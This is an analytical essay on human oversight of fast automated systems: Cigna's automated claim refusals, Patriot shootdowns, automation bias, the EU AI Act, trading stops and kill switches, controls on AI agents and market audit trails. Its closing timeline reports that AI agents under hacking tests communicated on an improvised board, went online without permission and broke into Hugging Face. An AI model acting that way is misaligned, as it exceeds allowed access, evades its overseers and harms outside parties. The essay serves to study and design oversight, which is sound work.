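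At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At 30 seconds each, they would have taken 2,500 hours, or seven or eight doctors working full time for the two months. At five minutes each, they would have taken about 75 doctors. Cigna could therefore have paid people to review these claims. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the system's development, said that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors. Former executives said that refusing a claim in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as the tests, so Cigna had previously paid many of these claims without review. PxDx let it refuse them without review, which moved the cost of any mistakes from the insurer to patients and their doctors.

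Cigna (2023) said the press coverage misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. In a longer statement, Cigna said that the software applied to about 50 low-cost procedures, that it automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked, and that medical directors reviewed the claims whose codes did not match. It added that the check came after treatment, so nobody was denied care. If the 94% figure held in early 2022, the 300,000 refusals came from about 5 million claims. That supports Cigna's point that PxDx mostly pays claims, but it does not show that the refusals were correct or that anyone examined them.

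ProPublica describes how Cigna wrongly refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. The medical director who signed the refusal letter had refused 121,000 claims in two months. Reviewing each for 30 seconds would have taken three people working full time. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed his medical record and found that the test was justified.

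Susser calls shifting burdens from one part of a decision process to another "displacement", and here the time Cigna saved became time van Terheyden spent on appeals. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal, so a low number of successful appeals would be poor evidence of how many refusals were wrong.

### The lawsuit over PxDx

Members of Cigna's plans sued in July 2023, saying their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using the software. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that argument. The judge held that the plans' plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

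The judge let the members proceed with their claim that Cigna had breached its duties to them, but at this stage he had to assume that their account was true. He has not found that Cigna's doctors worked as the members describe. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the members had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the treatments.

The case also shows how hard it can be for people to tell which process refused their claims. Three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, could not sue over PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal comes with a particular letter and that these three had not received one. They had no evidence to the contrary.

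Cigna (2025) has since denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. A fixed procedure for matching codes is an algorithm by the usual definition, but whether a doctor exercised any judgment matters more than the label.

Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October 2026 to represent 3 million members. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), trial is set for 30 November 2027, and a similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

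### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Unlike Cigna's doctors, who could have waited before signing, a crew facing an incoming missile cannot wait long. The US Army's Patriot air defence system can therefore identify targets and fire with little human involvement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

In March, a crew fired at a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the plane had not answered the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The crew approved the launch, relying mostly on the software's classification. A British military inquiry found that the software's criteria were much broader than the threat in Iraq required and that the crew's training had not focused on recognising false alarms. It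 also concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the plane if the crew had delayed firing.

In April 2003, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the system had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and that an officer ordered the launchers made ready. Nobody gave an order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired by itself. On this account, the officer expected the system to wait for approval before any launch, but it was set to fire unless someone stopped it.

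In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, reported that operators had learned in training to trust the software. It counted 41,000 coalition flights in an area with about 60 Patriot units. If each unit had observed each flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million opportunities for a mistake, and two shootdowns would be a rate of less than one per million. Those shootdowns killed three people, but errors were so rare that most crews had never seen the software be wrong. The task force recommended giving operators more control. The risk is that a crew that hesitates may respond too late to a real missile.

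### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues had 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnose six written cases with advice from a language model. All the doctors had 20 hours of training in using AI. For a random half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average and the others 85%, with an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% interval about 7 to 21). If the errors didn't lower scores on the other three cases, the drop on the cases with errors was about twice as large. The trial was small, and doctors might be more careful with real patients.

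In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience read about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

These figures suggest that the 50% recognition rate in the earlier example is optimistic. If reviewers recognised only 20% of the faulty decisions they saw, a company reviewing a 1% sample would make an average of 500 faulty decisions before anyone recognised one. Real faults are also much rarer than the errors in these experiments, and people tend to miss rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in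 a hundred did.

Reviewers may also avoid objecting when it makes more work for them. In a 2025 experiment with 2,784 participants, Jacob Beck and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong AI suggestions if they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. A doctor has the same incentive if refusing 50 claims takes one click but questioning one means opening a file.

### What the reviewer can change

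*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies systems by how a person's answers can affect the result. It models the system as a program that pauses at certain points to consult a person. A consultation counts as a "real query" only if the person's answer can change which results are possible, other than by stopping the program.

- In *trivial monitoring* there are no real queries, and the person can only let the program finish or stop it. A route planner offers a driver one route to accept or reject.
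- In *endpoint action* there is one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the result. The planner offers several routes and the driver picks one.
- In *involved interaction* there are several real queries. The driver and the planner work out the times, stops and type of route together.

The classification helps identify supervision that is only nominal. If Cigna's doctors could pay a claim after opening the file, they had endpoint action in principle. But if they signed whole batches unread, they were doing trivial monitoring at most. Similarly, if a company asks a reviewer many questions but ignores the answers, none of those questions is a real query.

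Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible, because it gives people the most influence and shows them more of what the machine is doing. But they assume in their mathematical model that the person answers instantly. If the company with a million daily decisions asked four 30-second questions about each, it would need more than 4,000 shifts a day instead of 1,040. They do list insufficient reaction time among the ways such systems fail, and they acknowledge that people do not behave as the model assumes. For example, a driver can answer 20 yes-or-no questions but cannot choose from a list of the million or so routes that the answers could specify, although the two tasks are mathematically equivalent.

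They also argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a result and assigning responsibility for it. A long exchange between a person and a machine leaves a fuller record but makes it harder to tell whose contribution led to a failure. This claim is probably too strong, because a fuller record makes attribution easier when an investigator can rerun the case with one of the person's answers changed. The trade-off is more serious when the case cannot be rerun.

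### Operators who take the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who had little control over an automated system's failure but absorbs the blame for it, which protects the system and its maker.

Chiodo and colleagues apply the idea to a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but had no category for someone crossing outside a crosswalk, and it spent 4.1 seconds misclassifying her. It first warned the operator 0.2 seconds before the impact, which is about as long as a person takes to react to a light. Uber expected the operator to hover her hands and foot over the controls, and she'd had nothing else to do for 19 minutes. She had been looking down for about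 six seconds, allegedly at her phone. Prosecutors charged her but not Uber, which settled with the victim's family.

If the operator had been watching the road, she might well have stopped in time, so her inattention was probably a but-for cause. So were the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian and its late warning, and Uber had given her a task that people do badly. Punishing one operator does little to keep the next one attentive through 19 uneventful minutes.

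Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, examined 41 policies requiring human oversight and concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He argued that such policies can do harm by making a faulty system look acceptable, because officials can point to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. Green would instead require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works.

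The Cigna case partly supports him. Each refusal carried a doctor's signature, which suggested that a doctor had considered the patient. But the plaintiffs are suing over the promise that a medical director would make the decision. Without that promise, they would have no such claim, so a requirement that a company has failed to meet can still help the people it harmed.

Defenders of human oversight reply that it works when reviewers have enough time, information and authority. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024), cited by Chiodo and colleagues, similarly require an overseer to understand the system, be able to intervene effectively, have the self-control to act on their own judgment, and share the oversight's aims. The outside doctor in van Terheyden's case had the file and the authority to overrule Cigna, and reached the right answer, though one case cannot show how often such reviewers succeed.

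A company can test its reviewers by secretly adding known errors to their work and counting how many they catch. Airport security services do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. The share caught is the recognition rate used in the sampling formula, and it would provide part of the evidence Green demands. If reviewers catch only 10% of the planted errors, the company should not count on them as a safeguard.

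### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include systems for credit scoring and hiring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. For some systems that identify people by face or other physical traits, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for certain police and border uses. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

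Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or a maximum caseload. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the word "effectively" rules out trivial monitoring, but a bank could still claim that ten reviewers and a 1% sample are proportionate. Courts have not settled this because the duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

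Software like PxDx would probably fall outside Article 14 even then. The list of high-risk uses covers pricing and risk assessment in health insurance but does not mention paying claims, and the Act's introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, may apply more broadly. Its Article 22 restricts decisions with serious effects that are based "solely" on automated processing, so companies have an incentive to add a person who only signs off on the decisions. In 2023 the EU's highest court limited this tactic in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score, even though the lender makes the final choice.

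## What can stop a fast system before its fault is understood?

One rule a supervisor can set in advance is an *automatic stop*, which halts or limits a system when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. It can work in less than a millisecond, and nobody has to diagnose the fault first. For example, software can block a $400 billion order from a trader who deals in millions.

Stock markets have used such rules for decades and provide most of the evidence about them. An order to buy or sell shares can be subject to several limits, only some of them automatic.

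| Limit | Quantity measured | Example of a threshold | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on one order | Its price or size | $2 billion in one company's shares | The trader, if the limit is only a warning |
| Limit on rate or total | Orders sent or money at risk | Set by each broker | The broker's risk staff |
| Switch that cuts off one firm | Nothing automatic | A person's judgment | Whoever controls the switch |
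| Pause in one share | Price against its recent average | 5% for a large US company | No trader |
| Halt of the whole market | An index against its last close | A 7% fall in the US | No trader |

### Checks on a single order

US brokers must check orders before they reach an exchange. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) introduced this requirement, and Knight's missing controls led to the first case under it. The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires brokers to reject orders that exceed appropriate limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates. The rule doesn't specify these limits, so each broker sets its own.

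The broker, not its customer, must control these limits. Under a narrow exception described in JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, a broker may hand some regulatory checks to a client that is also a broker, is better placed to run them and is not trading for itself. Firms must test their controls periodically, and the chief executive must certify them each year, according to *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body.

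A mistake at Citigroup's London office on 2 May 2022 shows how such checks can fail. A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of Citigroup's UK regulators, reconstructs what happened next.

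The trader checked one field on the screen for the basket's value. A data feed was down, so the software used −1 as the unit price and displayed −58 million. The trader saw the expected number and went ahead. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

Traders at Citigroup could dismiss warnings from soft limits but could not override hard limits. The basket produced 711 warnings, 65 of them from hard limits, in a single pop-up that showed only 18 lines without scrolling. The trader dismissed the soft warnings without having to read them all.

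The London desk had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had used one for about nine years. London did have a soft limit of $100 million, but missing market data kept the software from calculating the basket's value. The software reported this at the bottom of the list and let the order continue. The missing data weakened both the trader's check and the software's. Blocking every basket the software could not value would have stopped this one, but it would also have stopped some correct orders whenever the data failed.

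The hard limits on individual shares still blocked more than half the basket. The Prudential Regulation Authority says orders worth $196 billion reached the software that sells shares gradually. Global Trading's *FCA fines Citi £27.8m for systems and controls failures* gives the $189 billion figure from the UK's other financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Later controls suspended 242 of the 284 remaining orders, worth $163 billion.

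Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest of the order, about 14 minutes after selling began. That was 0.3% of the mistaken basket but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. The gradual selling mattered as much as the limits because it gave the trader time to notice the mistake. The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error* reports combined fines of £61.6 million.

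Blocking an order can also do harm. In May 2018 Citigroup meant to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split the order and resubmitted part of it in time, but they did not see the rejected sale until the market had closed. Citigroup bought 2 million shares with no matching sale, which pushed up the price, and lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

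### Limits on rate and total exposure

A limit on order size might not have stopped any of the millions of small orders that Knight's faulty router sent. Rule 15c3-5 also requires brokers to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total of credit or capital. Brokers can also limit how many orders their software sends in a short period.

Rate limits worked at Citigroup even though human monitoring failed. They accounted for most of the 242 suspended orders. A team covering for the main monitoring desk during a holiday did not act on 284 alerts about orders above $25 million. A separate risk team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the trading desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

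A limit on the total can still act too late. At Knight's average rate of $2.5 million a second, a total that updated every five seconds could overshoot the limit by more than $12 million. The total may also cover only part of a firm's trading. If a firm trades through ten systems, each with its own $5 million limit, a fault in all ten can put $50 million at risk.

People can also weaken a limit in advance by changing it. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, Citigroup staff raised one threshold from a 5% price move to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the 2022 mistake, during which it suspended only eight orders. In another Citigroup system, traders changed a limit on value 985 times in about 14 months without the approval the bank's policy required.

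### Switches that cut off one firm

Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires every firm that trades by algorithm to have a *kill function*, which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its waiting orders at every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Britain kept the same wording after leaving the EU, in its *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems*. Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality* lists the EU version as applying from 3 January 2018, with no known changes.

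Article 12 sets no threshold, so a person has to decide when to use the function. ESMA (2017), the EU's markets regulator, calls the function essential when an algorithm does not behave as expected. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have a similar power. They must be able to cancel a member's orders if the member asks and cannot cancel them itself, if the order book contains mistaken duplicates, or after a suspension.

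Cancelling waiting orders does not undo completed trades, and it does little to stop a program that keeps sending new orders, as Knight's did, unless the firm also disconnects the program. The switch also has to work the first time. Citigroup's trader saw an unexpected position at 9:07 but needed several attempts to cancel the basket, succeeding at 9:10:30. At the average rate of selling, Citigroup would have sold about $350 million of the $1.4 billion in those three and a half minutes.

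### Pauses in a single share

After the Flash Crash, US exchanges introduced limit up-limit down (LULD), which keeps each share's price within a band around its average over the previous five minutes. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the band for shares above $3 is currently 5% either side for large companies and the more heavily traded funds, and 10% for most others. If a large company's shares have averaged $25, they can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. The band doubles for large companies in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

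When the lowest asking price falls to the bottom of the band, or the highest bid rises to the top, a 15-second countdown begins. If traders neither fill nor cancel those orders in that time, trading in the share stops for five minutes. In 2025 there were 97,195 countdowns but only 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses per trading day. These counts do not show how many pauses prevented a mistaken price and how many interrupted a justified price change.

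US exchanges are also preparing to trade overnight, when there are fewer buyers and sellers. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved a wider price band of 20% for most shares between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., with a planned start on 6 December 2026. Trading will not pause automatically when a share's price reaches the edge of the band, but the exchange that lists the share can halt it. Any halt will last until the overnight session ends, when more traders are available.

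### The 1,278 halts of 24 August 2015

Share prices fell sharply at the opening on 24 August 2015. There were 1,278 trading halts that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, and 1,058 of them were in just 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold many companies' shares and trade like a share, as SPY does.

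Arbitrage normally keeps an ETF's price close to the value of the shares it holds. But that morning, safeguards against a crash kept nearly half of those shares from trading at the New York Stock Exchange's opening, so traders could not easily tell what the ETFs were worth. When the ETFs' own prices plunged, trading pauses also stopped anyone from buying the ones that had become too cheap. The safeguards were each reasonable alone, but together they left traders without the prices they needed.

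The pauses caused at most part of the disorder. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that 302 of 1,569 ETFs paused. The quarter of ETFs in their sample with the biggest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest. The quarter with the biggest drops in waiting orders were five times as likely to pause as the quarter with the smallest drops. An SEC analysis found that the gap between buying and selling prices was seven times wider than over the next five trading days, and wider in ETFs that paused more. Turmoil could have caused both the gaps and the pauses, and there was no control group without pauses.

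The reopenings also caused trouble. In SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*, brokerage executive Eric Noll said market makers often stayed out of the auctions that ended the pauses, which prolonged the cycle. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reports a complaint that five minutes was sometimes too short for the underlying markets to settle, so some ETFs quickly halted again. A longer pause would have given traders more time but left investors unable to sell for longer.

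Of the 231 ETFs that paused in Gerig and Murphy's sample, 180 did so in the first 15 minutes of trading, when the bands were twice their usual width. The ordinary bands now apply from the opening, so the same price swings would reach them sooner, though exchanges have also changed how they reopen shares.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

A market-wide *circuit breaker* halts trading when an index moves too far in a day. In the US, the thresholds are falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500. Kapronasia's *New circuit-breaker rules have been tested already* explains that the first two stop trading for 15 minutes and the third stops it for the rest of the day.

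China introduced its own circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in its CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended trading for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 the fall had reached 7%. On 7 January the two halts came at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., with about a minute of trading between them. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day.

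The thresholds were poorly chosen. BOFIT (2016), a research institute at Finland's central bank, noted that the rule would have suspended trading 20 times in the previous summer. The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six for the first two in the US. After the first halt, Chinese investors therefore had good reason to fear that they would soon be unable to sell for the rest of the day.

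### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Someone who needs to sell today may sell early if a trading halt looks likely. If enough people do this, they push the price to the threshold and cause the halt they wanted to avoid. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

The Chinese episode provides some evidence for the magnet effect. In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues studied second-by-second trading in Chinese index futures. Sudden price jumps became significantly more likely as the index approached the circuit breaker's threshold. They found no such relationship in a comparison period without the rule, even though the index moved far enough in that period to have triggered it. Demand to trade rose near the threshold, but the supply of waiting orders did not. The effect appeared only in the jumps, since neither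 ordinary volatility nor the chance of a further small fall increased.

This comparison is useful but uses only four trading days. Jian and colleagues say there was no major economic news then, but China's central bank set a markedly lower rate for the yuan on the morning of 7 January. Worried investors might have sold heavily that day even if there had been no circuit breaker.

A model can remove such differences by keeping everything else the same. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) simulates a market with and without a circuit breaker and finds that volatility rises sharply near the threshold. It also reports supporting evidence from real trading.

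Evidence from the halts of March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, points the other way. In *The magnet effect of price limits*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined nine of these halts in six countries and found that in most cases trading volume fell and prices became steadier as the halt approached.

Both results could be right. A 15-minute halt gives people little reason to sell early, whereas a halt for the rest of the day gives them a strong one. Investors in 2020 also knew their rules better than Chinese investors knew a rule that was a few days old. The rush to sell is therefore a good argument against closely spaced thresholds and long halts, but a weak one against halts in general. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests triggering halts by volatility instead of price. In its model, this reduces the rush because traders no longer have a fixed price to sell ahead of.

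### Slowing the contest

An exchange can also reduce the advantage of being fast. On most exchanges, the first order to arrive gets the trade. When the E-mini rises, offers to sell SPY at the old price are briefly too cheap, and traders race to take them before the sellers can cancel them. In a 2015 paper, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim found that these price gaps typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. Faster equipment affected which traders profited, but the profit from each gap hardly changed.

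They proposed *frequent batch auctions*, in which an exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. A trader who is a tenth of a millisecond faster benefits only if news arrives in the last tenth of a millisecond of a batch, which is one-thousandth of the time. Traders who want the same cheap offer must outbid each other. A large market can work this way, since Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every few seconds until March 2020, when it chose to switch to continuous trading.

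A smaller change is to delay incoming orders briefly. The US exchange IEX holds them for 350 millionths of a second, which gives its computers time to update the prices of certain waiting orders before a faster trader can exploit them. A delay that applied equally to everything, including those updates, would not help, because the fastest trader would still arrive first.

These designs make racing less profitable, but they do not give a supervisor time to step in. An exchange using batch auctions would have held 27,000 of them during Knight's 45 minutes, and Knight's router could have sent unwanted orders to every one. An exchange that adopted batch auctions would still need limits on how much each firm could lose.

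### How sensitive should a stop be?

Suppose a trading firm has a serious fault once every two years on average. Each fault loses $1 million a minute, and staff need 30 minutes to stop it by hand. The firm can install software that stops trading at a chosen loss, but ordinary bad luck will sometimes trigger it, and each false halt costs $200,000 in lost business. The yearly cost is:

**false halts × cost of each + faults × loss before the stop**

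| Loss that triggers the stop | False halts per year | Cost of false halts | Expected loss from faults | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic stop | 0 | $0 | $15 million | $15 million |
| $10 million | 1 | $0.2 million | $5 million | $5.2 million |
| $3 million | 5 | $1 million | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $1 million | 20 | $4 million | $0.5 million | $4.5 million |

Any of these stops is much better than none. The $3 million limit is the cheapest, because lowering it to $1 million would prevent another $1 million in losses from faults but add $3 million in costs from false halts.

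The best limit changes if false halts cost more or faults are rarer. If each false halt cost $1 million, the $10 million limit would be cheapest, at $6 million a year. It would also be cheapest if faults occurred once in 20 years. A firm usually knows what an hour's closure costs, but it has to guess how often a serious fault will occur.

The table's figures also depend on staff leaving the limit alone. With the $1 million limit, 40 out of 41 halts would be false, and staff who face 20 false halts a year may raise the limit or switch the stop off.

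### Limits on AI services and agents

A company can apply similar limits to an AI agent. It could require a person's approval for payments above $50, cap the agent at 20 emails an hour, and let it read a customer database but not delete records. Permission limits matter most when a single action can do all the damage, because a cap on rate or spending would take effect too late.

These limits work even if no one understands the agent's reasoning, as long as software outside the agent enforces them. An instruction in the agent's prompt is at best a soft limit. Rule 15c3-5 applies the same principle by giving the broker, rather than the customer sending the orders, control of the checks.

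The company also needs to limit total spending, because an agent could split a $200 purchase into four payments of $50, and 10,000 agents allowed to spend $50 a day each could together spend $500,000 a day. To cut off one faulty agent, the company has to know which agent took each action, as Article 12 requires of trading firms. It must also be able to cancel that agent's passwords and stop any tasks the agent has started elsewhere. Staged releases and rollbacks limit the harm from a faulty agent, but neither can recall an email the agent has already sent.

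Trading limits work partly because harm quickly shows up in a price or a position. Many harms from AI services have no such signal. A wrong dose in a chatbot's answer looks much like a correct one, and the illness may come days later, in a hospital that never contacts the company. The company can monitor substitutes, such as complaints or user ratings, but these can improve while the service gets worse. People liked ChatGPT's flattering update, so a stop tied to ratings would not have halted it.

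Stopping a service may also hurt people who depend on it. A blind person may use an assistant to read her letters, and a clinic may use one to answer calls at night. An agent that stops halfway through a transfer could withdraw money from one account without paying it into the other, much as Citigroup's staff resubmitted a purchase without its matching sale. The company can reduce this harm by switching off only the faulty function, returning to an earlier version it knows is safe, or letting an agent finish or reverse a task before it stops. It should also find out which other companies' software relies on the service, because those programs may keep using old information after it stops.

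## How soon do outsiders learn of a fault and its source?

A company that has stopped a faulty system can search its own records for the cause. Regulators and victims may have to combine records from several organisations, and they may not know which ones to ask. Stock market regulators have worked on this problem for decades, because one order can pass through several firms in a fraction of a second.

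### Matching records from different firms

Suppose an investor asks her broker to buy 1,000 shares. The broker passes the order to a second broker, which sends half of it to each of two exchanges. Four organisations now hold records of it, each under its own order number. Without a common identifier, an investigator has to match the records by company, size and time. If 50 other orders for 500 of the same shares arrived in the same second, the investigator can't tell which ones came from this investor.

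She also needs clocks that agree. In this example, firm B cancels its bids 30 milliseconds after firm A makes a large sale.

| Event | True time after 10:00:00 | Clock error | Recorded time after 10:00:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A sells | 20 milliseconds | 40 milliseconds fast | 60 milliseconds |
| Firm B cancels its bids | 50 milliseconds | 30 milliseconds slow | 20 milliseconds |

In the records, the cancellation comes 40 milliseconds before the sale. An effect cannot come before its cause, so the investigator would wrongly rule out the sale as the cause of firm B's withdrawal. She might suspect that the withdrawal prompted the sale.

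Both clocks in the example are within 50 milliseconds of the correct time, so they can differ by up to 100 milliseconds. Only timestamps further apart than that establish which event came first. Common identifiers also help, because they link the two firms' records of the same order. Firm A must have sent the order before firm B received it, whatever the clocks show.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

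After the Flash Crash, the SEC adopted a rule in 2012 requiring the stock exchanges and FINRA to build a single database of orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that regulators had previously pieced together data from several sources, which was slow and prone to error. The SEC approved a plan for CAT in 2016, and the exchanges and FINRA reported that it was fully working in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

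CAT covers US-listed shares and options, and many unlisted shares. Brokers and exchanges report each order when it originates, and then every routing, change, cancellation and trade. CAT links the firms' separate order identifiers into a chain from the first broker to the final trade. It also gives each customer a code, so regulators can follow one customer's trading across several brokers. But CAT does not cover futures, so in another Flash Crash it would miss E-mini orders like Waddell & Reed's and Sarao's.

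The CAT NMS Plan's *What are the CAT clock synchronization standards for CAT Reporters?* lists the permitted clock errors as 50 milliseconds for brokers, 100 microseconds for exchanges and one second for manually handled orders. Kara Stein, then an SEC commissioner, objected to the brokers' limit before the SEC approved the plan. According to Markets Media, she said regulators could work out the sequence of only 8% of unrelated share trades if clocks were off by 50 milliseconds.

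Her objection is strong for brokers' records. On the day of the Flash Crash, orders for SPY responded to changes in the E-mini within seven or eight milliseconds, so several rounds of reactions could fit inside the tolerance for brokers' clocks. The objection matters less for events at exchanges, whose clocks can differ by at most 200 microseconds. FINRA also makes brokers keep a five-year log of how they synchronised their clocks, which could help an investigator identify doubtful timestamps.

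The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is too slow to help anyone stop a faulty system. Regulators receive the finished chains of linked order records by 8 a.m. on the fifth trading day after the trades, according to Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025), though they can ask for an interim version sooner. That is still much faster than in 2010, when regulators' staff took nearly five months to publish an explanation of the flash crash, although they spent part of that time analysing the data.

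In 2016 the SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the 2025 budget was over $248 million. One reason for the higher cost is that the plan allowed for 58 billion records a day, while CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 600 billion per trading day.

Savings cut CAT's 2026 budget to about $156 million, but some of them reduce what investigators can find. Newsfile's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs* (2026) reports that CAT's operators may now delete all data more than three years old. US authorities accused Sarao nearly five years after the Flash Crash, so in a similar case involving shares, the records could be deleted before anyone looked for them.

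CAT's critics also object to the government collecting data on people it does not suspect of wrongdoing. The original plan included customers' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers. One commenter told the SEC that collecting such information violated Americans' constitutional right to privacy. The SEC dropped these requirements in stages from 2020, and in January 2026 it let the operators delete the personal data they already held.

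A regulator who wants a customer's name must now ask the broker. This does little to hinder investigators, because the customer codes still link each person's orders, and investigators seldom need a name until they know which orders matter. The SEC is still asking how to prevent its own staff, or an exchange's, from using CAT to monitor someone for personal or political reasons.

On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed taking direct control of CAT and paying for it with money from Congress. Katten's *Letting the CAT in* explains that CAT's 29 owners had made it difficult to run, and that brokers would keep reporting much the same information under similar clock rules. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* notes that some conservatives had wanted to abolish it. The public has 60 days to comment once the government formally publishes the proposal.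 Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* reported in August that changes were unlikely before late 2027.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

No comparable database links what an AI agent does at one company with what happens at another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's incident report and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

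| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes the affected internal system offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
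| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible, tells Hugging Face and starts containing them |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

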